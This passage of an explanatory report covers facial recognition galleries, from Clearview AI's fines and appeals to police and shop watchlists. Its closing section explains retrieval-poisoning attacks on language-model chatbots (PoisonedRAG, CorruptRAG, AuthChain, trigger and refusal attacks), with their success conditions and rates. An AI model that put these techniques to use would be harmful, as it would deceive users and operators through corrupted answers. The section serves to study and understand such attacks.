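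According to Arntz, ClarityCheck says it does not use facial recognition. An ordinary image search looks for similar pictures, whereas facial recognition compares templates of faces. A rule limited to face templates might therefore not cover ClarityCheck, even though it advertises its search as a way to identify anyone in a photo.

### The European fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify people. It has no general exception for photographs that are already public. Several regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis, and most ordered it to stop collecting their residents' data and delete what it held.

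| Date | Country | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Italy | €20 million |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7.5 million |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million |
| May 2023 | France | €5.2 million, for ignoring the 2022 order |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

The first French decision gave Clearview two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. The company sent no proof of compliance, and the €5.2 million equals 52 days of penalties. The Dutch regulator said it was also considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

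No regulator appears to have collected any of this money. Clearview has no office or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. The EU fines total €95.7 million, which may be more than Clearview could pay. The Seventh Circuit noted that in 2022 the company was too short of money to make a large immediate payment to American plaintiffs. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview and PimEyes, calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR that is going badly.

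In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could affect executives who travel to Europe, even if the company keeps its money elsewhere.

No regulator has publicly confirmed that Clearview deleted a whole country's photographs. Australia's privacy regulator ordered it to do so in 2021, but announced in 2024 that it would not pursue the matter further.

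### The argument over jurisdiction in the UK

Clearview has challenged the British fine. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears first appeals against the Information Commissioner's decisions, ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview worked for foreign law enforcement and security agencies.

In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. The UK's version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains that monitoring does not require anyone to be actively watching. One company's processing can also relate to monitoring that another organisation carries out. The Upper Tribunal sent the case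 back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was right.

Clearview then received permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of appeal, based on a written argument by Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. Clearview's own written argument was not public, so this account of its position comes from an opponent.

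- Clearview says that it does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour.
- It says that its processing does not "relate to" monitoring by its customers either.
- If the court rejects that second claim, Clearview says that the processing still falls outside the law because it serves foreign states.

According to Privacy International, Clearview loses if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour. To win, Clearview must therefore succeed on the first ground and at least one of the other two.

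The first ground is hard to settle. A single search can return pictures from ten years of weddings, protests and holidays, which show where a person went and with whom, and Clearview gathered them before any customer asked. However, Clearview can fairly say that it supplies matching pictures and never follows anyone.

Privacy International replies that only foreign governments can claim state immunity, and that a private company does not acquire it by selling to them. It adds that Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. If the court accepted Clearview's position, a company could collect the same photographs but avoid British privacy law by choosing foreign governments as its customers.

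More than the fine is at stake, since Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. A photograph rarely shows where the person in it lives, so the company cannot easily pick out UK residents and delete only their images. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even if Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide the rest of the case.

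### Canada

Clearview had a contract with Canada's national police, the RCMP, but left the country in July 2020 after the federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began investigating. In February 2021, the four commissioners jointly reported that the company had broken Canadian law. The three provincial commissioners then issued orders, and Clearview argued that provincial law could not apply to an American company with no Canadian customers.

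British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected Clearview's argument in February 2026. The court said that, under this argument, any company that gathered personal information through a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy law (Greer, 2026, *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches*). The Court of Quebec also ruled against the company in 2026.

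Alberta's Court of Appeal followed on 4 December. Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*, gives two reasons why the court found a sufficient connection between Clearview and the province. Clearview had marketed and sold its services there before July 2020, and it had built its business in a way that made collecting Albertans' faces unavoidable. The second reason matters more for other companies because it would apply even to a scraper that never had a customer in Alberta.

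Clearview partly won at an earlier stage in 2025, when a lower Alberta court found that parts of the province's privacy act and regulation infringed freedom of expression, according to WeirFoulds' *Breaking Boundaries*. The act let companies use "publicly available" information without consent, but defined the term so narrowly that ordinary search engines would also have broken the law. The judge widened the exception but still upheld the order against Clearview, because the act separately requires a reasonable purpose for collecting personal information. Under that approach, a law can allow general web search and still forbid a face gallery built from the same pages.

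The orders are modest. British Columbia's order requires Clearview only to make its "best efforts" to stop collecting images of residents' faces and to delete those it has, according to Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. A stricter order would be hard to obey for the reason Clearview gave in London. But it is hard to check whether Clearview has made its best efforts, because an outsider would need to know which photographs the company had tried to identify as Canadian, and how.

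### The American settlements

The only measure known to have changed Clearview's business came from Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face templates, and it lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued Clearview under the act and settled in May 2022.

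Under the ACLU's *Exhibit 2 Signed Settlement Agreement*, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database, except where access complies with BIPA. Macy's had been a customer before the settlement, and plaintiffs allege that Clearview had also let some members of Congress search the database. The ban does not limit Clearview's work for federal agencies or state agencies outside Illinois, according to the ACLU's *Signed Consent Order* (2022). A separate five-year ban on sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, should end in May 2027.

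The settlement limited who could search the gallery but did little to restrict which photographs Clearview could add to it. Clearview agreed to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results and to keep trying to filter out photographs from the state, but it could still scrape photographs from everywhere else.

A second group of lawsuits sought money for people across the United States. Because Clearview could not afford a large payment, the lawyers agreed in 2023 that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or went public. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the claim or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the money, each from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

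None of the eight original class representatives accepted the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Every representative who approved it came from a favoured state, where class members would get more than one share of the money. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share.

The objectors, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, had a more basic complaint that the deal effectively required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. The payout would have risen with Clearview's value, so the people in the gallery would have profited from the company's growth. The court did not think this made the settlement unfair. It also accepted that the deal could leave the crawler running, since Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily and a trial might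 have used up its money. The parties can now negotiate again, and the court said a new settlement need not resemble the old one.

### Is the gallery worth having?

Clearview's other main defence is that its gallery solves crimes. According to ICE's contract, the software supports a broad range of investigations, including identifying and locating suspects. American investigators have used Clearview to identify children in abuse images, and in 2022 the company offered its service to Ukraine's defence ministry to help inform the families of dead Russian soldiers, as Biometric Update's *Clearview AI plans to offer face biometrics services to banks* reported. A gallery of custody photographs would be nearly useless in such cases, because most soldiers and abused children have never been arrested.

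These examples show that the search can succeed, but not how often. A fair estimate would need the number of searches, the share that identified the right person, and the number of innocent people police then investigated. Success stories leave out the last two figures, and a gallery of this size is especially likely to contain a convincing look-alike.

The usefulness of face searches also doesn't determine who should hold the collection. A legislature could allow searches for missing children with a judge's authorisation and still forbid a private company to keep images of everyone's faces for any agency that pays. The Canadian rulings come close to this distinction because they address whether Clearview's own purpose was reasonable, regardless of what a particular police officer hoped to achieve.

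### The EU's ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has addressed scraped galleries directly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Article 5(1)(e) applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
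3. The system fills the database through untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The ban has no exception for police or for pictures that people posted themselves. A violation can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would still have trouble collecting the fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

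The ban does not cover scraping aimed at a particular person or group. A police force could, for example, use software to gather every online photograph of one suspect. The article sets no number of such searches above which the scraping counts as untargeted, so an agency could build a large gallery by repeating them for thousands of people.

The ban on scraping probably also would not cover a purchase of arrest photographs like the one Clearview attempted, because buying photographs is not scraping. It probably would not cover a gallery of voices either, or a set of faces that a company uses only to train a model and never to identify anyone.

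The article is hardest to apply to existing databases. It prohibits systems that "create or expand" a database, and a customer who searches a finished one arguably does neither. On that reading, a company that completed its scraping before February 2025 could go on selling searches without breaching the article. Clearview would find this harder to argue, because its crawler keeps adding photographs and a customer arguably uses the whole system, crawler included. The GDPR and the EU's data protection rules for police apply to searches of both finished and growing databases. A ban on searching unlawfully scraped databases, whenever they were built, would be a simpler way to close the gap.

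### Asking for one's own face to be removed

European law gives people a right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it erased. The operator of a scraped face gallery can usually find someone's pictures only by running a face search, so a person who wants to use these rights first has to send the company a photograph.

France's regulator found that Clearview made it harder than necessary for people to access their data or have it erased. The company let people see only data from the previous 12 months, allowed two requests a year, and answered some people only after they had written repeatedly. It answered some erasure requests only partly and ignored others.

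What the operator erases also matters. In January 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete the template of Matthias Marx, a German who had complained, but the order did not cover the photographs. If the company keeps a photograph, it can compute a new template from it within moments, and even if it deletes both, its crawler can collect the photograph again.

To prevent this, an operator can keep a template of the person's face on a separate list and hide any results that match it. The filter misses some old or blurred pictures of the person and hides some pictures of strangers who look similar. Hill reported that explicit photographs of one woman reappeared on PimEyes after she had opted out, and the site's owner said that people might need to submit several pictures. To disappear from the results, the person must also trust the company with a permanent template.

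### Altering photographs before posting them

Some people have tried to make their photographs useless to scrapers. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a free program that changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people barely notice. The changes, called a cloak, move the picture's embedding towards that of a different person. If a company scrapes only cloaked photographs of someone, it learns the wrong location for their face, so an ordinary photograph taken on the street should fail to match.

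In terms of the distances used by FaceNet, let x be the posted photograph, δ the cloak, y a later picture of the same person, and f the face recognition model. Fawkes searches for a δ that is too small to see but makes

‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖²

larger than the threshold for a match. If the threshold is 1.1 and the distance rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the system misses the person.

The program protected users in more than 95% of tests, and in more than 80% when the scraper also had some uncloaked pictures of them. It defeated commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii in every experiment. People downloaded it more than half a million times.

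*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains why the protection doesn't last. The user chooses δ once, against models that exist at the time. After the crawler has copied the picture, the user can't change that copy, but the company can replace f with a newer model g and recompute all its templates. The design of δ doesn't guarantee that ‖g(x + δ) − g(y)‖² stays large. If the new distance is 0.6, the person becomes searchable, even in photographs that were safe for years.

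The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar program called LowKey. Newer face recognition models recognised people in pictures that had fooled older ones, without being trained to resist cloaks. A company that doesn't want to wait for newer models can download the cloaking program, apply it to pictures of people it can already identify, and train a model to ignore the changes. The researchers also used cloaked pictures to train a detector that picks them out, so using the program can draw attention to someone.

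An updated cloak can protect only photographs that a user has not posted yet. It cannot protect photographs already in the gallery, or uncloaked ones that friends, employers and newspapers publish.

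## Who may be placed in a police or shop gallery, and who may search it?

Police, border agencies and shops mostly search galleries of people who have been arrested, applied for a licence, crossed a border or been suspected by a shop worker, rather than galleries built by scraping.

| Gallery | How people enter it | How long they stay | Who searches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK custody photographs | Police photograph them after an arrest | Often for years, even without a conviction | Police forces across the country |
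| Maryland driving licences | They apply for a licence or identity card | The state's law on face searches sets no limit | Licensing officials and police |
| UK passports | They apply for a passport | At least until the passport expires | Passport officials, and the Home Office on behalf of police |
| US border records | They cross the border or apply for a passport or visa | Up to 75 years for many foreign travellers | Border officers and immigration officers in the street |
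| South Wales Police watchlists, 2017–2018 | Officers choose them, mostly from custody photographs | Up to 24 hours after the cameras stop | Officers at that deployment |
| Rite Aid's list of suspects, until 2020 | Shop staff suspect them, or police circulate their picture | Indefinitely | Staff in any store with the system |

Most official photographs were first taken for another purpose. A passport office, for example, uses them to stop one person from obtaining two passports. Face recognition lets an officer who has a picture but no name search the same collection, without anyone taking new photographs of the people in it or contacting them.

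### Limits on which galleries police may search

Maryland's police began searching arrest photographs by face in 2011. Two years later the state added its driving licence photographs to the same system. The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a report by Georgetown Law researchers, found no sign that the press had noticed. It said the system then held over 7 million licence and identity card photographs and over 3 million arrest photographs, and that nobody had audited it.

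The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, limits which photographs police may search. In a criminal investigation, they may compare a probe image only with licence and identity card photographs from Maryland or another state, or with arrest photographs held by a law enforcement agency. The law therefore approved the 2013 merger eleven years after it happened.

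Police may search any other gallery if they have an agreement with its owner about how the owner collects images. The agreement must end if the owner seriously breaches those terms. This requirement is weaker than a ban on scraped galleries because the statute doesn't say which methods of collection are acceptable. A company could sign an agreement that describes untargeted scraping and continue to scrape without breaching it.

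The statute also limits searches to listed crimes, such as violent offences, human trafficking, child abuse and stalking, although the list includes any crime that poses a "substantial and ongoing threat to public safety". An ordinary shop theft, like the one Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for, would not usually qualify. Police may not run live searches, and a trained person must check each result before anyone uses it in an investigation. A match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US police need for an arrest.

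Some local rules are stricter. Police in Montgomery County who find a suspect through a face search must choose a different photograph of that person to show a witness, according to Government Technology. This partly addresses the risk that a witness will confirm a likeness the algorithm selected, but it helps less if the suspect resembles the culprit in every photograph.

In Britain, police must ask the Home Office to run face searches of passport or driving licence photographs, and each request must meet set criteria, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Campaign groups obtained figures in 2025 showing that searches of passport photographs rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023. A government consultation that closed in February 2026 asked whether police should be able to search both collections.

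### Border photographs on officers' phones

Maryland's limits apply to criminal investigations, and a state has little power over federal immigration officers. Since 2025, those officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces in federal records.

The app uses the border agency's Traveler Verification Service, among other systems. At an airport, this service compares a passenger with a small gallery, such as the passport and visa photographs of people booked on the same flight. 404 Media reported in 2025 that the app could draw on about 200 million images, that people could not refuse a scan, and that the government would keep the new photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

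With a false match rate of one in a million, a search among 300 passengers would wrongly match a stranger about once in 3,300 attempts. A search among 200 million images would return about 200 wrong matches each time. To keep the false positive identification rate at 0.1%, the agency would need a false match rate of about one in 200 billion. Officers also take their pictures outdoors, often of people who do not want to face the camera.

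In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government over its immigration operations, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. That month, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for a woman whom officers detained in Oregon. At least one name was wrong, but one case cannot establish an error rate, and the government has not published one for field use.

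A correct match can still lead an officer to an incorrect record. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes British plans to use live face recognition for immigration enforcement that does not involve a criminal investigation. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. The Home Office would have to correct these errors before it put people on a watchlist, because a better algorithm would not fix them.

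### Who may be on a police watchlist

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a van with face recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street. The force had loaded three watchlists. The first contained one suspect in a serious crime, the second contained 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third contained 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests.

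Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said he had been within ten feet of the van, challenged the force in court. He won on appeal in 2020, and the judgment, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, remains the main British authority on watchlists.

Under human rights law, police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules that tell people, at least roughly, when officers may use a power. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the force could use the cameras.

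One police document allowed the force to list people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court accepted that the first three categories were objective. The fourth could cover anyone who interested the police. A second document, meant to assess the system's effect on data protection, left that category out.

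*Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) notes that Bridges also won because the force had not properly assessed the effects on data protection and had not met its equality duty. He lost his argument that the particular deployments were disproportionate. The ruling therefore requires clear criteria but not short lists. "Everyone suspected of a crime in South Wales" is a clear category, and it included people suspected of minor offences.

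The court called it crucial that the system almost instantly deleted the data of passers-by who matched nobody on the watchlist, without anyone looking at it. South Wales Police also deleted each watchlist within a day, which made it hard to answer people who later asked whether they had been on one. From October 2018, the force could reconstruct a list from the record numbers of the people on it. The custody photographs stayed in the main database.

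The government announced a new law in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. The law would let police use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and ministers would consult it on a binding code of practice for police.

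This answers the court's question about places more directly than its question about people. The judges had suggested that deciding who can be on the list might also settle where cameras can go, since police should put them where they expect to find those people. But a rule about "wanted people" sets few limits until the law defines who counts as wanted.

In the Home Office's own example, police at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. Apparently, police wanted to check the other 79 but had no reason to arrest them. Parliament may decide that such checks are justified, but it would need to list them as a separate category.

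William Webster, who oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the act and which it would leave to the code. The choice affects watchlists because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an act. The government had not yet introduced the bill when he wrote on 17 November.

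### What a shop must do before it lists someone

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and added tens of thousands of people to its gallery. Staff took pictures from security video, photographed people with phones and sometimes copied driving licences. Customers did not know about the system. By July 2020, most entries had no name.

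Rite Aid's quality standards for gallery pictures required even lighting and a face turned towards the camera, but staff regularly ignored them. One picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period. Over 99% of the picture's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of them and marked every one of those as a bad match, but the picture stayed in the gallery.

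Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 stores. Most entries came with instructions for staff to approach the person and ask them to leave. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another, they called the police about a Black woman who had matched a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

These are the FTC's allegations. Rite Aid settled without admitting them, and ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* quotes the company as saying it fundamentally disagreed with them. However, the complaint relies heavily on Rite Aid's own records of alerts, and some of those alerts must have been wrong because they placed the same person in New York and California at almost the same time.

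The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them. If the company used such a system after that, it would have to:

- have a reasonable basis for adding each person, and tell them why, unless safety prevented this
- set and enforce written standards for image quality
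- review the gallery at least monthly and remove any image linked to two or more wrong alerts
- delete images after at most five years, unless the law required it to keep them or the person agreed
- investigate complaints and reply within set deadlines.

The rule about two wrong alerts is stricter than it looks. Suppose a chain compares 200,000 visitors a day with every face on its list, and each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Each picture would cause, on average, two wrong alerts about every ten days. To keep its list, the chain would have to raise the match threshold or let each store search only for people suspected in its area. Either change would have prevented many of Rite Aid's errors. But the rule works only if staff record the outcomes of alerts, and Rite Aid's staff failed to do so for about two thirds of them.

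Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so its experience will not show how well these requirements work.

### Shops in Australia, New Zealand and Britain

Decisions elsewhere have depended largely on why a shop lists people and how far it shares the list. Australia's privacy commissioner ruled in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had unlawfully scanned customers in more than 60 stores. In 2025 the commissioner made a similar finding against Kmart, which had used face recognition to catch people making fraudulent returns. A tribunal overturned the main finding against Bunnings in February 2026. The tribunal accepted that Bunnings could scan people without consent to deal with serious theft and violence against staff, but found that the company had not informed customers properly.

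New Zealand's privacy commissioner approved a narrower face recognition system in June 2025, which Foodstuffs North Island had tested in 25 supermarkets the year before. Each store kept its own list of people involved in serious incidents, left children off it, and deleted other shoppers' faces almost immediately. The system scanned faces about 226 million times and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The commissioner still asked for improvements, including a higher match threshold.

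In Britain, Facewatch runs a gallery of suspected offenders that many shops use. The Information Commissioner found in 2023 that the company had broken data protection law, but closed the case after it agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and serious offences. A shared gallery can spread a shop worker's mistake to other shops. In 2025, two Home Bargains stores in Manchester ejected Danielle Horan after someone added her to the gallery on a mistaken accusation of stealing toilet roll. The system had recognised her correctly, so checking her receipt before listing her would have revealed the error, but testing the algorithm would not have.

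The British government plans a separate code for businesses, and Webster asked how anyone would enforce it. William Page of the University of Birmingham argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private operators should follow consistent standards in public spaces. Those standards should not give shops the same power as police to place people in a gallery, because a shop has no court warrant to rely on and usually has only its own account of what happened.

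### How long an arrest photograph should last

In 2012, the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept custody photographs of two people who were never prosecuted, one of them a 12-year-old boy. The judges told the police to change their policy within months.

The Home Office's 2017 review let people without a conviction ask the police to delete their photographs, and said that police should normally agree. Otherwise, forces could keep the photographs until a scheduled review, often years later. Police usually have to delete the fingerprints and DNA of people who are arrested but never convicted, without waiting for a request.

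Few people used the new right. The Press Association reported in 2018 that 37 forces had received 67 requests and granted 34. Many people presumably did not know that police still had their photograph, or that they could ask for its deletion. Ministers said that automatic deletion was impractical because local custody systems were not linked to national records of convictions, so staff would have to delete photographs by hand.

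Each search of a gallery adds to the risk that a person in it will be wrongly matched. If police search a national gallery 300,000 times a year, and each search has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a particular person, that person can expect about 0.3 false matches a year, or nearly two in six years. Someone whose face resembles many others can expect more. Deleting a person's photograph after an acquittal removes this risk, whereas a better algorithm only reduces it.

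Police can reply that an old photograph may identify someone without a conviction who later commits a crime. The same is true of fingerprints, which Parliament chose to have deleted. Photographs are treated differently largely because of computer systems, which will not improve soon. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the authorities abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database. The Home Office's November announcement sets no deletion date for custody photographs.

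### Do wide galleries find more people?

The best argument for a wide gallery is that it is more likely to include the culprit. In the earlier example of 100 searches without a threshold, 60 culprits were missing from the gallery. If police add driving licence photographs and only ten culprits are still missing, the number of searches that rank an innocent person first falls from 60 to about ten. A licence gallery also spreads the risk of a false match across most adults instead of concentrating it on people with past arrests, who in many places are disproportionately Black.

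The ten remaining look-alikes will be more convincing, however, and millions of people will be in a police search because they got a driver's license. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many culprits the added photographs identify. The Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) refers to many documented successes and calls the technology indispensable against child exploitation and trafficking, but successes alone cannot settle the question. Maryland's police must now publish how many searches they run and how many matches lead to further investigation, but not how many of those matches were correct.

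In Britain, the Home Office credits fixed live cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The arrests included people wanted for rape and kidnap, which is a benefit. But its announcement gives no figures for how crime changed in similar areas without cameras, or for how many of these people the police would soon have found anyway.

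Better evidence comes from New Zealand, where an evaluation compared supermarkets trialling face recognition with other supermarkets and estimated that the technology reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The trial supermarkets used short, local lists, so the result supports narrow galleries but doesn't measure what a wider one would add.

Searches for missing people should be judged separately from criminal searches. Maryland's limits on galleries do not apply when police are trying to identify someone who is missing, dead or unable to give their name. A false match for an unconscious patient can distress the wrong family, but a hospital can usually correct it with a phone call or a fingerprint check, and nobody is jailed because of it. A legislature can therefore allow a wide search for that purpose without letting police search the same gallery in every criminal investigation.

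## How can added text change what a language model answers?

One wrong passage in a document store can make a chatbot give a false answer, just as one wrong entry in a shop's facial recognition gallery can get an innocent customer ejected. In retrieval poisoning, someone adds text to a collection so that the system retrieves it and answers differently.

### The two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a successful attack. The added text must be among the passages the system retrieves for the target question, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer.

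Library A's chatbot can illustrate both. Suppose it gives the model the two passages closest to a user's question. The library's own three sentences lie at squared distances of 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80 from the question "How long may I keep a book?", and the closest one gives the true answer, three weeks. A prankster who wants the chatbot to answer "three months" tries adding three texts, one at a time.

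| Added text | Squared distance | Does the model receive it? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long page about the café that mentions three-month loans in its last line | 2.00 | No | Three weeks |
| "How long may I keep a book?" | 0.00 | Yes | Three weeks |
| "Loans last three months." | 0.03 | Yes | Three weeks or three months |

The café page never reaches the model, and the repeated question reaches it but contains no answer. With the last text, the model receives two sentences that contradict each other. If the prankster adds another false sentence that is also closer than 0.08, the two false sentences fill both places and the true one does not reach the model.

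A large collection does little to protect against an added text, because that text competes only with the passages closest to the question. Another million documents about gardening would not protect the library's chatbot from an added text on a different subject.

Mu and colleagues note that the added text must also override what the model learned in training. This is easy when the text gives a library's loan period, which the model has probably never seen, and harder when it names a different capital for France.

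Zou and colleagues also tested texts designed to meet only one condition. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, texts that only repeated the question were always retrieved but produced the chosen answer just 3% of the time. False paragraphs with nothing added to help retrieval made up nearly half of the retrieved texts and produced the chosen answer for 69% of the questions. On another question set, they produced it every time. Ordinary misinformation or an honest mistake in a company manual can therefore meet both conditions by accident.

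### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues attacked three collections. Two came from Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and the third held 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each. They then added five texts per question. Each text repeated the question, so that the system would retrieve it, followed by about 30 words of false information that GPT-4 had written. The system passed the five passages closest to the question to the model.

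The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. For M questions,

attack success rate = (number of questions i for which LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ) / M

where Qᵢ is a question, Rᵢ the wrong answer chosen for it, D the original collection, Γ the added texts, and E the retriever, which returns the five closest passages.

The attack success rate was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three collections with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. The rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models. The attack also succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions against a chatbot that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages.

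In Zou and colleagues' study, the attacker needed to know the questions and be able to add text to the collection, but could not read it, query the language model or examine the retriever. Giving the attacker access to the retriever's internals did not improve the results with PaLM 2.

For the first collection, the added texts made up 96% of the top five retrieved passages, so the model usually had no original passage to compare them with. The high success rate therefore mostly shows that a model will repeat a claim when all the retrieved passages support it.

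The scoring was also slightly lenient because it counted any reply that contained the chosen answer, even one that mentioned the answer to reject it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, GPT-4's rate on the first collection fell from 97% to 92%, although PaLM 2's rose by one percentage point.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) later compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 62% of questions from the first collection, even though the system retrieved its false texts as reliably as before. PaLM 2 was no longer available, so the study used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, both to write the false texts and to answer the questions. When the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the texts and GPT-4o-mini still answered, the success rate rose to 84%, which shows that attacks of this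 kind can improve without any change to the target.

### One passage instead of five

Five near-identical texts about one question are easy to notice, and an attacker may be able to add only one. If the model receives five passages, a single added text leaves four places for others. According to *One Shot Dominance* (2025), a single text often fails because models tend to give answers that several passages support and answers that agree with what they learned in training.

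Researchers later designed attacks to overcome both preferences. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which adds a single text presenting the correct answer as out of date. The attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three collections and four models, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when also limited to one text. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the chatbot.

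AuthChain, the method in *One Shot Dominance*, writes one document that addresses every part of a complicated question and supports the false answer with recent dates and respected institutions. Its average success rates across six models were 77.8%, 87.0% and 81.5% on the same three collections.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a short story about how experts came to change their minds, and succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. Its main test was much less demanding than the earlier ones because many passages that might have competed with the false one were missing. The test kept the passages known to be relevant to the chosen questions but removed nearly everything else, leaving between 115 and 9,139 honest passages instead of millions.

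These attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow documents that claim to be updates. Operators want this tendency because when a company changes its holiday policy, the chatbot should follow the new document and ignore the old one. A model that rejected every claimed update couldn't do this, and a document's wording can't establish whether the update is real.

### Refusals and triggers

An attacker may prefer that the system give no answer. For example, a company might want a shopping assistant to reply "I don't know" when customers ask about a product recall. In the benchmark, the three attacks of this type made the system refuse to answer 59% to 87% of targeted questions from the first collection. A user cannot easily tell whether the system refused because of an attack or because the documents lack the answer.

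Other attacks depend on a trigger, such as a company's name. The system retrieves the added text only when a question contains the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the whole question, and tests that don't include the trigger reveal nothing unusual.

The success of trigger attacks depended heavily on how the retriever measures similarity. Two methods that used ordinary words as triggers, BadRAG and Phantom, made the system refuse 35% and 0% of questions when it used cosine similarity. With the dot product, the rates were 81% and 97%. The dot product of a question q and a passage p is

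q · p = ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ

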